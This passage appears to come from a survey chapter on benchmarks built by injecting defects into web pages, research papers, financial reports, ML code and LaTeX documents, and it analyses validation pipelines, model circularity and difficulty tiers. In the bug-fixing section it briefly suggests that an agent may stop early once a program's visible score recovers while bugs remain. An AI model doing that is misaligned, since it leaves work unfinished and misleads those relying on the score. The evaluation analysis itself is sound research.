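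The auditor's test set had 42 pages in English, Danish and German. Thirty pages contained one to four injected violations each, 57 in total, and 12 were clean. The violations included text smaller than 12 pixels, cramped lines and buttons smaller than 24 pixels. The auditor found all 57 and reported nothing on the clean pages. On every page, the checks that failed were exactly the expected ones.

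Wanscher and colleagues chose the eight kinds of violation to inject and built the auditor to measure those properties, which makes its perfect result less surprising. The result shows that the injections worked and that the auditor measures those properties correctly, but it doesn't show how the auditor would perform on other problems or on complicated commercial sites. Twelve clean pages are also too few to rule out false alarms. An auditor that wrongly flagged one clean page in five would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 12.

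This narrowness is acceptable for checking injected defects, since the builder already knows what should be wrong with the page. Wanscher and colleagues use the auditor to check repairs, and accept a repair only if it reduces the number of violations and introduces no new kind. In a test with deliberately harmful style rules, this procedure rejected all 126 candidates. A builder could reverse the procedure and accept an injection only if it introduces the intended violation and no other new kind.

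Measurement can also reveal problems that a model overlooks. The guideline on contrast that Mehta and colleagues use requires a ratio of at least 3:1 between parts of the interface, such as the border of an input field, and the colours next to them. The ratio is

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. To inject a contrast violation, the instructions tell the teacher to find borders in a standard light grey and make them white or almost white. That grey, called `gray-300` in the style framework used for these pages, has a luminance of about 0.66. Against a white background its contrast is

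(1 + 0.05) / (0.66 + 0.05) ≈ 1.5

The original border's contrast ratio is already well below 3:1, yet the comparison instructions describe the clean version as having "clearly defined borders". The teacher therefore confirms a change from faint to invisible, rather than from acceptable to unacceptable. If it also marks pages with such borders as free of contrast violations, their labels are wrong. A program that calculated the ratio would have found the problem before the injection.

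Many violations have no such formula, so a builder still needs a person or a model to judge them. For example, a program can measure the size of a "No thanks" link, but it can't easily determine whether the wording is meant to make people feel guilty.

### Defects that the checking model misses

A checking model skews a benchmark much as a thin test suite does. It discards edits that have no effect, as intended, but it also discards real defects that are too subtle for it to detect, which may be the hardest ones. The builder cannot easily tell the two apart.

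An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a builder injects 100 defects that all really appear, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. The checking model confirms 95% of the obvious defects but only 25% of the subtle ones:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Share that are subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects that really appear | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Defects the model confirms | 57 | 10 | 15% |

Suppose a system finds 90% of obvious defects and 30% of subtle ones. It would score 66% on the full set of 100, but it scores 81% on the 67 that the builder keeps. The benchmark therefore overstates the system's detection rate by 15 percentage points, even though it contains no false labels.

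Mehta and colleagues' instructions to their teacher show this pressure towards obvious defects. For low contrast, the teacher must make parts of the page "nearly invisible" rather than slightly faded. For text that doesn't fit its box, it must cut off at least half the content, and clipping a single word is explicitly not enough. This procedure would therefore reject a button that cuts off the last word of its label, even though that fault is common on real websites.

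Extreme changes seem to be required because the screenshots are small. The browser renders each page at 1,200 by 1,500 pixels, and the pipeline shrinks the images to 448 by 544. A button 24 pixels high, the minimum size in the accessibility guidelines, shrinks to about 9 pixels, and a one-pixel border to about a third of a pixel. The problem may be worse than the instructions suggest. According to them, a box 320 pixels high will fill about 60% of the screenshot, which is true in a browser window 530 pixels high, but on a page rendered at 1,500 pixels the box fills 21%.

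Larger screenshots would help, but vision models would still miss some defects. Yu and colleagues warn that current models can miss fine typographic faults, such as uneven spacing between letters. If a benchmark builder injected 100 such faults and kept only those that one of these models confirmed, few might remain, probably the worst ones.

The bias is harder to notice when the checking model and the tested model have similar weaknesses. If both overlook the same faint border, the checking model removes it from the benchmark, and the tested model never loses a point for missing it. Using a different company's model as the checker may reduce this overlap, but only if the two models make different mistakes.

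A builder can avoid part of the problem by using a program to establish that a defect exists. Wang and colleagues already compare the two versions element by element, which can reveal a shift of a few pixels that a model would miss in a screenshot. The comparison also picks up differences that don't matter, so the final decision still requires a model to name the symptom. Their human reviewers saw only defects that the pipeline had accepted, so the review gives an estimate of how many inert defects got through, but not of how many real ones the model rejected. To measure that, a builder could include some rejected defects in the review without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

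## Checking errors of meaning in papers and reports

A false claim in a proof or a financial report doesn't crash anything, and the page looks as normal as before. Running or rendering the clean and altered versions therefore can't confirm the defect. For an error of meaning, "the defect appears" has to mean that a competent reader could establish the error from the document. The builder has three questions to answer about each edit:

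- Is the altered text wrong?
- Does the error matter to the document's conclusions?
- Can a reader find it without outside information?

He and colleagues illustrate one type of financial error with figures on the demand for artificial hip joints. The correct version gives a total of 285,995 units, divided into three kinds with 102,264, 173,303 and 10,428 units. The faulty version changes the last figure to 1,042, so the parts add up to 276,609 instead of the stated total. Anyone can find the error by adding up the numbers. The error matters only if the document draws a conclusion from the smallest category.

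Another of their examples removes the words "down 3.79% week-over-week" from a sentence about the price of coke. The shortened sentence is still true, but the deletion counts as an error because such documents normally include a comparison. A reader who doesn't know this convention has no way to detect the error.

An edit can also introduce an error that can't be found by reading the paper. If a benchmark builder changes a model's accuracy from 91% to 81% everywhere a paper reports it, the paper misreports its experiment, but nobody could tell without rerunning the experiment.

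Finding an error "without outside information" still requires some background knowledge. In one example, an insurance contract wrongly cites China's regulations on government investment for the meaning of "basic medical insurance". Only someone who knows roughly what those regulations cover would notice the error. The benchmark's builder has to decide what a competent reader in the field knows, then make sure that this reader can find the error without consulting another document.

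### Breaking a paper's main claims

Xi and colleagues start from the question of importance, since each of their errors has to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The error must also be a conceptual flaw, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the text alone. It may involve edits to several passages. The rest of the pipeline removes unsuitable errors:

1. A fresh instance of the same model rejects edits that openly announce an error or merely point out a limitation the paper already has.
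2. Another instance rejects errors that it considers too easy.
3. A program looks for the original passage in the LaTeX source and makes the replacement only if the match is better than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A poor match usually means that the model misquoted the paper.
4. The model lists every passage that the error affects, since changing an algorithm's stated goal, for example, can make its stated running time wrong too. A fresh instance then reads the altered source, knowing that someone has broken a claim, and tries to find the error. If it succeeds, the pipeline discards the error.
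5. The altered source has to compile to a PDF. If a paper still has several errors, each in its own copy, the pipeline picks one at random.

| Errors remaining | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity filter | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model's opinion on difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching to the source | 2,971 | 1,358 |
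| After the model's attempt to find them | 1,560 | 632 |
| After compiling | 1,287 | 468 |
| One per paper | 448 | 265 |

The validity filter removed only 0.5% of the errors. Graduate-level researchers judged 118 of the inserted errors and rejected eight (about 7%). Six were among Gemini's 59 and two among GPT 5's 59. The rejected edits restated assumptions, reworded simplifications or repeated known limitations.

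Discarding the errors that the model found probably raised this share, because an edit that isn't an error gives the model nothing to find and so tends to remain. If 3% of the candidates were invalid and the model found half of the valid ones, the invalid share would rise to nearly 6%. A builder who filters for difficulty therefore needs to recheck validity afterwards.

Chance also partly determined which errors passed the filter. The filter kept only errors that GPT 5 had failed to find in its own set, yet GPT 5 found 30.9% of the final 265 in the test. The test differed in using PDFs and a more lenient scoring rule, but Xi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the filter would have removed a few more errors.

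In the test, a model returns up to ten passages, ranked by importance. A program compares each one with the passages that the error affects. If *d* is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn passage *x* into passage *y*, then

similarity = 1 − *d* / max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

where |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths in words. A model that quotes a 20-word sentence with six words wrong gets 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. Anything above 0.5 counts as a detection. The program also compares runs of whole sentences, so that quoting slightly too much or too little doesn't matter. A language model acts as a second judge, and a match by either method is enough.

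This metric closely matches human judgement. Two annotators agreed on 253 judgements about whether a model had found an error. The metric credited 68 detections, of which the annotators accepted 62, and it missed only one other that they accepted. But the word comparison gives credit for quoting the right passage even if the model objects to something else in it. The stricter rule in *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests judgements of machine-learning research designs, requires a critique to identify which element changed, how it changed and why the change is a flaw.

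In 2025, GPT 5 had the best score on *FLAWS*. It found 39.1% of the errors when its first ten passages were counted, but only 9.0% when just the first was. Newer models have done much better on similar tests.

### Requiring evidence in the paper

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, injected errors into 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. Their pipeline starts from places in the text instead of claims:

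1. Extract. A program finds equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs that make claims or describe experiments, and lists the kinds of error that each can hold. Only a proof, for example, can have a missing case.
2. Generate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chooses some of these places and writes the altered text. It also explains how a careful reader could verify the error from the paper alone.
3. Validate. A program rejects edits that change nothing, overlap another edit or garble the LaTeX.
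4. Verify. A program gathers up to five passages from elsewhere in the paper that use the same symbols or terms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers four yes-or-no questions about the edit.
5. Inject. A program applies all the surviving edits to the paper.

| Question for the verifier | Answer needed | Reason for rejection otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the altered passage well formed on its own? | Yes | Looks like a typo |
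| Is there specific evidence to judge it against? | Yes | Not an error |
| Does the altered passage contradict that evidence? | Yes | Not an error |
| Is the change cosmetic or typo-like? | No | Looks like a typo |

For example, a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. (On the number line, a compact set is closed and doesn't extend to infinity.) An edit that drops "on a compact set" makes this theorem false, because *f*(*x*) = *x* is continuous on the whole number line and grows without limit. The verifier should keep this edit if the paper later applies the theorem in a way that depends on the missing condition. It should reject an edit that renames the index of a sum from *i* to *j*, since the sum stays the same.

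The checklist covers whether the text is wrong and whether a reader could establish this from the paper. It doesn't directly cover whether the error affects the paper's conclusions. The verifier makes an exception for flaws that need no second passage, such as treating a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Nguyen and colleagues verify edits before injecting them, and their five stages don't include a recheck afterward. One edit may therefore alter the passage that exposes another, since the 74 papers contain 3,365 accepted edits, with a median of 46 per paper. Builders of the web benchmarks described earlier rechecked their defects after combining them.

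One of the authors then audited 40 edits, ten of each main type, and judged 33 valid, two not true errors and five ambiguous. Some of the doubtful edits were malformed numbers. In one, the program had replaced only part of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Others were unsupported claims that no identifiable passage contradicted. The valid share is 82.5%, or about 80% after weighting the types by how often they occur in the benchmark. With only 40 edits audited, the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 91%.

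The best system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. It found 71.6% of the injected errors in a subset of 24 papers. GPT-5.5 alone, with a single prompt, found 59.8%. Six models run in OpenAIReview found 83.3% when their detections were pooled.

If the audit's figure were exact and systems got no credit for doubtful edits, recall couldn't exceed 82.5%. The pooled result is slightly higher, so the systems probably did get some credit for them. Poor edits can raise recall as well as lower it, because some, such as a malformed number, are easy to report as wrong.

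GPT 5's 39.1% and GPT-5.5's 71.6% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress from one model to the other. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model that inserted them could find, put one error in each paper and allowed at most ten answers. Nguyen and colleagues didn't filter errors this way, put many in each paper and didn't limit the number of answers.

### Errors made by deletion

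*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by removing information from the paper.

Omissions are hard to detect because the remaining text can still be true. If an edit deletes the number of participants who dropped out of a study, a reader has to know that papers should report that number and notice that it is missing.

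*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) compares the two kinds of error. Its GPT-4o system looks for passages about a study's assumptions and judges whether they are adequate. The system caught 86% to 91% of the flaws written into the text, but only 45% of those made by deletion. In the six deletion cases it missed, it answered "unknown" instead of calling the study sound. That answer is reasonable when the evidence is gone, so a benchmark builder who includes omissions has to decide whether to count "the paper doesn't report this" as a detection.

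### Two ways to check many errors

*PaperAudit-Bench* and the financial-documents benchmark both put several errors in each document, but they check those errors very differently. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models each write 10 to 20 errors for each of 220 conference papers. For each error, the model had to copy the original text character for character so that a program could find and replace it. The errors also had to be spread across at least four sections of the paper.

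These rules make edits traceable, but they don't establish that the new text is wrong. Tu and colleagues write that quality control removes failed or implausible errors, leaving more than 10 of about 15 per paper, but the appendix they cite for this describes only these mechanical rules. The rules can also misplace an edit, because the program replaces the first match. If the same phrase occurs in the abstract and the results, an edit meant for the results changes the abstract instead.

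The lack of a check on meaning matters most for categories such as "rhetoric bias", which covers exaggerated claims of novelty or effectiveness, because whether an adjective overstates a result is often a matter of opinion. Detection systems had more trouble with exaggeration than with contradictions. This may be because exaggeration is harder to detect or because some of these edits aren't clearly errors.

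He and colleagues check each error twice. In the first check, GPT-4o, which wrote the errors, sees the altered passage in context and decides whether the error is suitable. For calculation errors, it writes out the formula that connects the numbers instead of giving a verdict. If a company cancels 5.76 million of its 1.411 billion shares, for example, the formula is 1.411 − 5.76/1000 = 1.405. This is a better use of a model because anyone can check the formula.

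Three financial experts then review each remaining error, and the majority decides. They delete an edit if the edited sentence is correct, if nobody could infer the mistake from the context, or if the edit causes a second error, as when changing a unit makes two figures inconsistent. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. They were also supposed to allow at most four errors per document, but the finished benchmark averages 4.2, so they can't have applied that rule everywhere.

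The rule about inferring mistakes from context (the third question at the start) is hard to apply to omitted financial details and ambiguous wording, which both remain in the benchmark. GPT-4o found 90% of the wrong units, 49% of the omitted details and none of the ambiguous wordings. Some ambiguous wordings may be errors only to someone who has seen the original sentence.

### Comparing reviews before and after the damage

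All the benchmarks above test whether a system pointed to a particular error. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, instead tested whether damaging a paper's logic changes the review it receives. They reasoned that a reviewer can't mention every problem, so a missing comment about one flaw proves little, but that across many papers, reviews of the damaged versions should be more critical than reviews of the originals.

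They describe a paper's logic as a chain. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. A model breaks one link in each damaged version:

- At the level of findings, it might turn a correlation into a cause or remove a stated condition.
- At the level of conclusions, it adds a claim that the experiments don't support, such as a further "improvement of 7%".
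- At the level of results, it weakens a number, for instance from 0.907 to 0.807, so that a conclusion no longer follows.

A reader needs little information beyond the paper itself to check whether its conclusions and findings follow. Three researchers checked a sample of 92 damaged versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. But their agreement on this was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, they disagreed about whether adding the word "significant" creates a false statistical claim.

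The design also includes harmless edits, such as switching between British and American spelling, adding small grammar mistakes or moving tables to the end. These show how much a review changes when the paper's logic stays the same. The final set has 391 damaged and 540 harmlessly edited versions of 133 papers. For each version, Dycke and Gurevych measured the change in the review's number of comments about soundness, share of positive statements and overall score.

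Faulty logic had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures, for any of the 12 reviewing set-ups they tested. To rank the set-ups, they divided the difference between the two average effects by the standard deviation of the effect of harmless edits:

*z* = |average effect of damage − average effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation for harmless edits

If damage lowers the score by 0.3 on average, harmless edits lower it by 0.1, and the standard deviation is 1, then *z* is 0.2. The best set-up had an average *z* of 0.126 across the three measures. An artificial reviewer, built to check the method, paraphrases the original review, adds a comment about the injected flaw and lowers the score. It reached a *z* of 1.70, and the test detected its reaction on all three measures.

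The artificial reviewer shows that the method can detect a clear reaction, but it had an easier task than the real reviewers because it paraphrases an existing review and so changes little from one version to the next. The real reviewers' output varied much more: after harmless edits alone, the overlap in what their reviews asserted ranged from 27% to 57%. A real reviewer might therefore have noticed some flaws without shifting the averages enough to stand out, so the result shows only that the reviews didn't respond reliably to faulty logic.

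The models in this test, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now several generations old. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a cruder change. It replaced the names of datasets and metrics in 100 well-rated research proposals with names from a different field, and the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models in that benchmark were still not critical enough of subtler, naturally occurring flaws.

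Review scores also fall when a paper contains many errors. Tu and colleagues found that with more than ten injected errors per paper, GPT-5's average overall score fell only modestly, from 7.27 out of 10 to between 6.41 and 6.63, depending on which model had written the errors. They compared only original and corrupted papers, so their result doesn't show how much harmless edits would have changed the scores.

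*ProReviewer* (2026) reuses 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers but returns to the more direct test of whether the review names the injected error. This avoids losing a correct comment in an average, but it requires a judge. The model used as the judge agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.73), but 12% of the detections it credited were wrong, typically because the review had criticised the altered claim for some other reason.

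### When models write, check and solve the errors

The main objection to these benchmarks is that they are circular. Language models write most of the errors, often check them, and are then tested on finding them. If different models tend to produce and look for the same kinds of mistakes, the benchmark may measure how well models recognise errors written by other models.

| Benchmark | Writes the errors | Checks the errors | Human check of the errors |
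|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 | The same model | 118 errors, 110 valid |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 errors, 33 valid |
| Tu and colleagues | Eight models | Mechanical rules | None reported |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Every error left after GPT-4o's check |
| Dycke and Gurevych | GPT-4o-mini | A language model | 92 damaged versions, 90% harmful to soundness |

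Circularity can raise or lower scores. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their errors may lean towards mistakes that are obvious to language models, which would overstate reviewers' ability to find the errors experts care about. *FLAWS* filters out errors that the inserting model can find, so related models may score lower than they would on unfiltered errors.

One response is to use different models to insert and detect errors. Tu and colleagues tested every detecting model against errors from eight writers, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported errors that match an injected one. On errors written by OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.1, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 44.6 and GPT-5 at 42.1. On errors Claude had written itself, it scored 47.3, ahead of GPT-5 at 38.7 and Gemini at 35.4. A benchmark with only Claude's errors would therefore have ranked these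 models differently from one with only o4-mini's. Xi and colleagues leave out of their ranking any results where the same model inserted and looked for the errors.

The model that writes the errors also affects how hard they are to find, but filtering out easy ones may matter more. GPT-5's errors were the easiest to find in *PaperAudit-Bench*, but in *FLAWS* all five models found them harder to find than Gemini's. This is probably because GPT-5 had rejected 81% of its own valid errors in *FLAWS* as too easy, while Gemini had rejected only 16%.

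Separate roles can't rule out a blind spot that all the models share, which would keep a whole kind of flaw out of the benchmark. Models do differ in what they miss, since pooling their results raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3% in one benchmark and from 71% to 93% in another, but this evidence covers only errors that made it into the test.

Human audits are stronger evidence that the errors are real, but they don't show whether anyone would find the errors unaided, because the auditor usually sees the altered passage and often an explanation. Confirming an error is clearly easier than finding it. In the financial benchmark, experts agreed closely about errors already pointed out to them, while two second-year finance students who read 100 of the documents without that help found 61% of the general errors and only 44% of the reasoning errors. Experts might have found more.

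Mechanical checks depend least on a model's judgement. A program can recompute a total, or confirm that a number in the text differs from the one in a table. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) injects errors at three levels of severity, requires every edit to pass a mechanical validator, and tries again when an edit fails. But a program that compares numbers can't detect that a proof assumes its own conclusion, or that an experiment lacks a fair comparison.

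A benchmark that relied on mechanical checks alone would therefore over-represent errors in numbers and symbols, which could change its results considerably. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of the small edits to equations.

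## Setting and balancing difficulty

A single score over many defects doesn't show whether a system does poorly on all of them or only on a few hard ones. Benchmark builders therefore often sort items into difficulty tiers, each containing items meant to be about equally hard. They usually assign the tiers before testing any system, based on something they control, such as the number of defects or the kind of fault. Results published in 2026 show how well several of these schemes predict how hard the items are for systems.

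### Counting the defects

The simplest way to make an item harder is to add more defects. Wu and colleagues did this in *BuggyMLE* with 22 machine-learning repositories. They started with many bugs in each repository, removed them one at a time, and saved copies when ten, five and one were left. All three tiers use the same 22 repositories, so no tier has harder code than another. A fourth tier, "50 Bugs", has 23 to 60 bugs per repository. It is less comparable because Wu and colleagues first roughly doubled the size of each repository.

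A system solves a task only if it fixes every bug and restores the program's score. In results from November 2026, covering 14 models with one attempt per task, the best solve rate fell from 95% with one bug to 9% with about 50. These are the figures for three of Anthropic's models:

| Model | Measure | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks solved | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
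| | Bugs fixed | 95.5% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tasks solved | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| | Bugs fixed | 90.9% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Tasks solved | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Bugs fixed | 77.3% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 54.6% |

Haiku's results are the easiest to interpret. When the number of bugs per task rose from one to ten, Haiku fixed about the same share of bugs, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 77% to zero. The tasks were harder because Haiku had to fix ten bugs, each about as hard as before, instead of one.

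If a system fixes each bug with probability *p*, and its success on one bug doesn't affect its success on another, it fixes all *n* bugs with probability

*p*ⁿ

Opus 5.5 fixed 95.5% of the single bugs, which predicts these solve rates:

- Five bugs: 0.955⁵ ≈ 79%
- Ten bugs: 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 63%

It actually solved 31.8% and 13.6%. One explanation is that bugs are harder to fix when a program has several. They can mask one another, and the program's score can recover while some bugs remain, which gives an agent a reason to stop early. If there is only one bug, the agent has to fix it to restore the score.

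But the 95.5% is also a shaky estimate, because it comes from only 22 tasks, 21 of them solved. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, which would predict 29% at five bugs and 8% at ten, slightly below the actual results. The other tiers contain more bugs and so give better estimates of *p*. Opus fixed 82.7% of the 110 bugs in the five-bug tier, and 0.827⁵ is about 39%. It fixed 80.9% of the 220 bugs in the ten-bug tier, and 0.809¹⁰ is about 12%. Both predictions are fairly close to the actual solve rates, so most of the drop in Opus's solve rate probably comes simply from having more bugs to fix in each task.

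The formula fails completely in the largest tier. Even for a repository with only 23 bugs, it predicts a solve rate of 0.549²³, or about one in a million, yet Opus solved two of the 22 tasks. Its success on different bugs can't have been independent. It must have done much better in some repositories than in others, and such variation raises the solve rate. For example, a system that fixes every bug in half the repositories and 60% of the bugs in the rest fixes 80% on average. The formula predicts that it will solve 11% of ten-bug tasks, but it will solve about 50%.

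Adding enough bugs to each task can make almost any benchmark look unsolved. A system with a 99% chance of fixing each bug, independently of the others, would still fail about 40% of tasks with 50 bugs each. The share of tasks fully solved may be the right measure for someone who needs the whole program to work, but a low score is little evidence that any of the bugs is hard. The share of bugs fixed is better evidence of that. Sonnet 5.5 fixed a larger share of the bugs in tasks with about 50 bugs than in tasks with five, although it fully solved none of the larger tasks.

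Yu and colleagues also set difficulty by the number of defects. PaperFit-Bench has 60 easy papers with one or two edits, 80 medium papers with three or four, and 60 hard papers with five to eight. They call these tiers "empirical difficulty groups", although they assign papers by the number of edits and not by how systems perform. Each tier contains different papers, and edits that move a paper to another template become more prominent in the harder tiers, so the number and kind of defects change together. The counts are also uncertain because most edits were checked only by compiling the paper. A paper with five recorded edits may have only four visible defects, which would put it in the medium tier.

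In May 2026, Yu and colleagues ran their repair agent with four language models on 20 of the papers, of which six were easy, eight medium and six hard. GPT-5.4 had the best visual score on the easy and medium papers, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the hard ones. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5-pro, scored within 0.14 points of each other out of 5 in every tier. Yu and colleagues attribute the change in the top-scoring model to chance, which is reasonable with six or eight papers per tier. The hard papers therefore didn't separate these models any better than the easy ones did. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the visual score gives credit for a partial repair, so extra defects don't reduce it as sharply as they reduce an all-or-nothing solve rate.

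### Predicting difficulty from the code

Wu and colleagues also wanted a scale that would place their tasks alongside other coding benchmarks. Their Code Complexity Index uses ten measurements of a repository and its correct repair, and no information about the model being tested. The measurements form three groups:

- Repository size: lines of code, number of files, and depth of the folders.
- Dependencies: the number of links between files, and the longest chain of links.
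- Size of the repair: files changed, separate blocks changed, lines added, lines removed, and the net change in lines.

Wu and colleagues calculated the index from eight public benchmarks. For each measurement, they took the median over a benchmark's tasks, converted it to a logarithm, and expressed it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average benchmark. They then averaged the measurements in each group and rescaled the results, which gives every benchmark a score for size (*R*), dependencies (*D*) and repair (*P*). If *s* is the share of tasks that a model solves, the fitted equation is

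log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = constant + 0.64*R* − 0.34*D* − 0.99*P*

The index reverses the signs, so that a higher number means a harder benchmark:

index = 0.99*P* + 0.34*D* − 0.64*R*

Finally, they rescale it so that the easiest of the eight benchmarks scores 0 and the hardest scores 1. The size of the repair has the largest effect. If *P* rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, a solve rate of 50% falls to about 27%.

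Surprisingly, the sign on repository size implies that tasks in larger repositories are easier. Wu and colleagues explain it as an adjustment for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which combines large repositories with small repairs. That benchmark has an index of 0 and an average solve rate of 71%, while ProgramBench, where models rebuild whole programs from scratch, has an index of 1 and a solve rate of 0%.

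The index accounts for 95% of the variation in average solve rates between the eight benchmarks, but a formula with several adjustable numbers can fit eight points closely by luck. In an ordinary linear regression on eight points, three random, irrelevant measurements would explain 43% of the variation on average. As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues predicted each benchmark's average solve rate using a formula fitted to the other seven. The predictions were off by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and no coefficient changed sign in any of these fits. Some errors are larger, since DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have almost the same index (0.68 and 0.69) but solve rates of 27% and 11%.

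In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues varied repair size within the same 200 repositories instead of comparing unrelated benchmarks. They had one model inject changes into 1, 10 or 30 separate blocks of code, then tested six other systems on the results. All six tended to solve fewer tasks as the number of blocks grew. This supports using repair size to control difficulty, but it doesn't test the index's other two parts, because the repositories stayed the same.

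Repair size also grows with the number of bugs, so the index can't distinguish ten easy bugs from one difficult bug that needs changes in ten places. It also ignores what the code means. In *BuggyMLE*, every model that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug had more trouble with silent bugs, which affect the final predictions but not the validation score the agent sees. Realistic bugs were harder too. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated most realistic and 27–28% of the others. But a silent, realistic bug may need only a one-line repair, which would give it a low index.

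### Sorting by kind of fault

Venkateshmurthy assigns tiers in *TeXFix-Bench* according to what is wrong with the document:

- Tier 1 covers surface and structural faults, such as a missing bracket, an unclosed block or a missing import.
- Tier 2 covers faults such as a wrong command or a missing argument.
- Tier 3 covers what Venkateshmurthy calls realistic author patterns, such as a package that needs a special compiler setting, or packages loaded in the wrong order.

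The benchmark has 6,364 items in Tier 1, 2,620 in Tier 2 and 1,453 in Tier 3. In August 2026, Venkateshmurthy reported results for seven models: Grok-4.3, Codestral-2508, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models' repairs compiled in 71.5% of attempts in Tier 1, 71.4% in Tier 2 and 66.9% in Tier 3.

Some of those attempts failed because the model returned an empty or unfinished answer. Among usable answers, the rates were 86.0%, 84.6% and 76.1%, which makes Tier 3 look more clearly harder. But the order of the tiers varies by format. In Markdown, Tier 3 was the easiest, perhaps because Markdown converters tolerate errors. Venkateshmurthy calls the overall finding "largely a null result" and treats the tiers as labels within each format, not as a general scale.

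The format itself mattered much more. Repairs compiled in 90.2% of attempts for Markdown, 74.2% for LaTeX and 60.3% for Typst, a range of 30 points, compared with less than five between tiers. Single operators also varied more than the tiers did. These were the hardest, by the share of usable answers that compiled:

| Fault | Repairs that compiled |
|---|---|
| Missing import in Typst | 17.5% |
| LaTeX package that needs a special compiler setting | 31.8% |
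| Unclosed formula in Typst | 48.4% |

By Venkateshmurthy's definitions, the missing import and the unclosed formula both seem to belong in Tier 1, the tier for supposedly superficial defects. One line repairs a missing import, but the model has to work out that line from names used elsewhere in the document, whereas the repair for a stray bracket is usually clear from the surrounding text. In a smaller test on LaTeX, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a document that compiled for 95.6% of the stray-brace faults.

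A benchmark builder can control how hard a fault is to find separately from how hard it is to work out the repair. BART, a 2015 program that injects errors into databases to test data-cleaning software, controls both separately.

Suppose a database has the rule that rows with the same postcode must have the same city, and the builder changes one "Leeds" to "York". The result depends on how many other rows share the postcode:

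| Other rows with that postcode | Can software detect the error? | Can it tell what the city should be? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, because no rule is broken | No |
| One, which says Leeds | Yes | No, because either row could be wrong |
| Nine, which all say Leeds | Yes | Probably, because nine rows agree |

The edit is the same in all three cases, so a tier based on the kind of edit would treat them as equally hard. The same kind of edit can also vary in difficulty in papers. If a paper gives its sample size in two places and a builder changes one, a reader can see that the numbers conflict but not which one to correct. If the paper gives it in five places and the builder changes one, the reader can make a good guess.

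### Depth and distance in an application

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang and colleagues) describes difficulty by where a defect is and where its symptom appears. A defect is deep if a user needs at least three actions to reach it from the entry page. This threshold is based on a web designers' rule of thumb that users should be able to reach any function in about three clicks. A symptom is far if it appears only after the user leaves the screen where they triggered the defect, and near otherwise.

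In results from November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven agents that saw only screenshots and could take up to 300 actions in each application. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5.5. The others used a simpler agent program that Wang and colleagues wrote, with six different models. The table gives each agent's recall, with the number of defects in each group:

| Agent | All (95) | Shallow (72) | Deep (23) | Near (87) | Far (8) |
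|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 72.2% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| Simple agent with Opus 5.5 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 47.8% | 43.7% | 25.0% |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.4% | 27.8% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 12.5% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.3% | 25.0% | 26.1% | 26.4% | 12.5% |
| Simple agent with GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.9% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 25.0% |
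| Simple agent with Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.7% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Simple agent with Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 6.3% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 0% |

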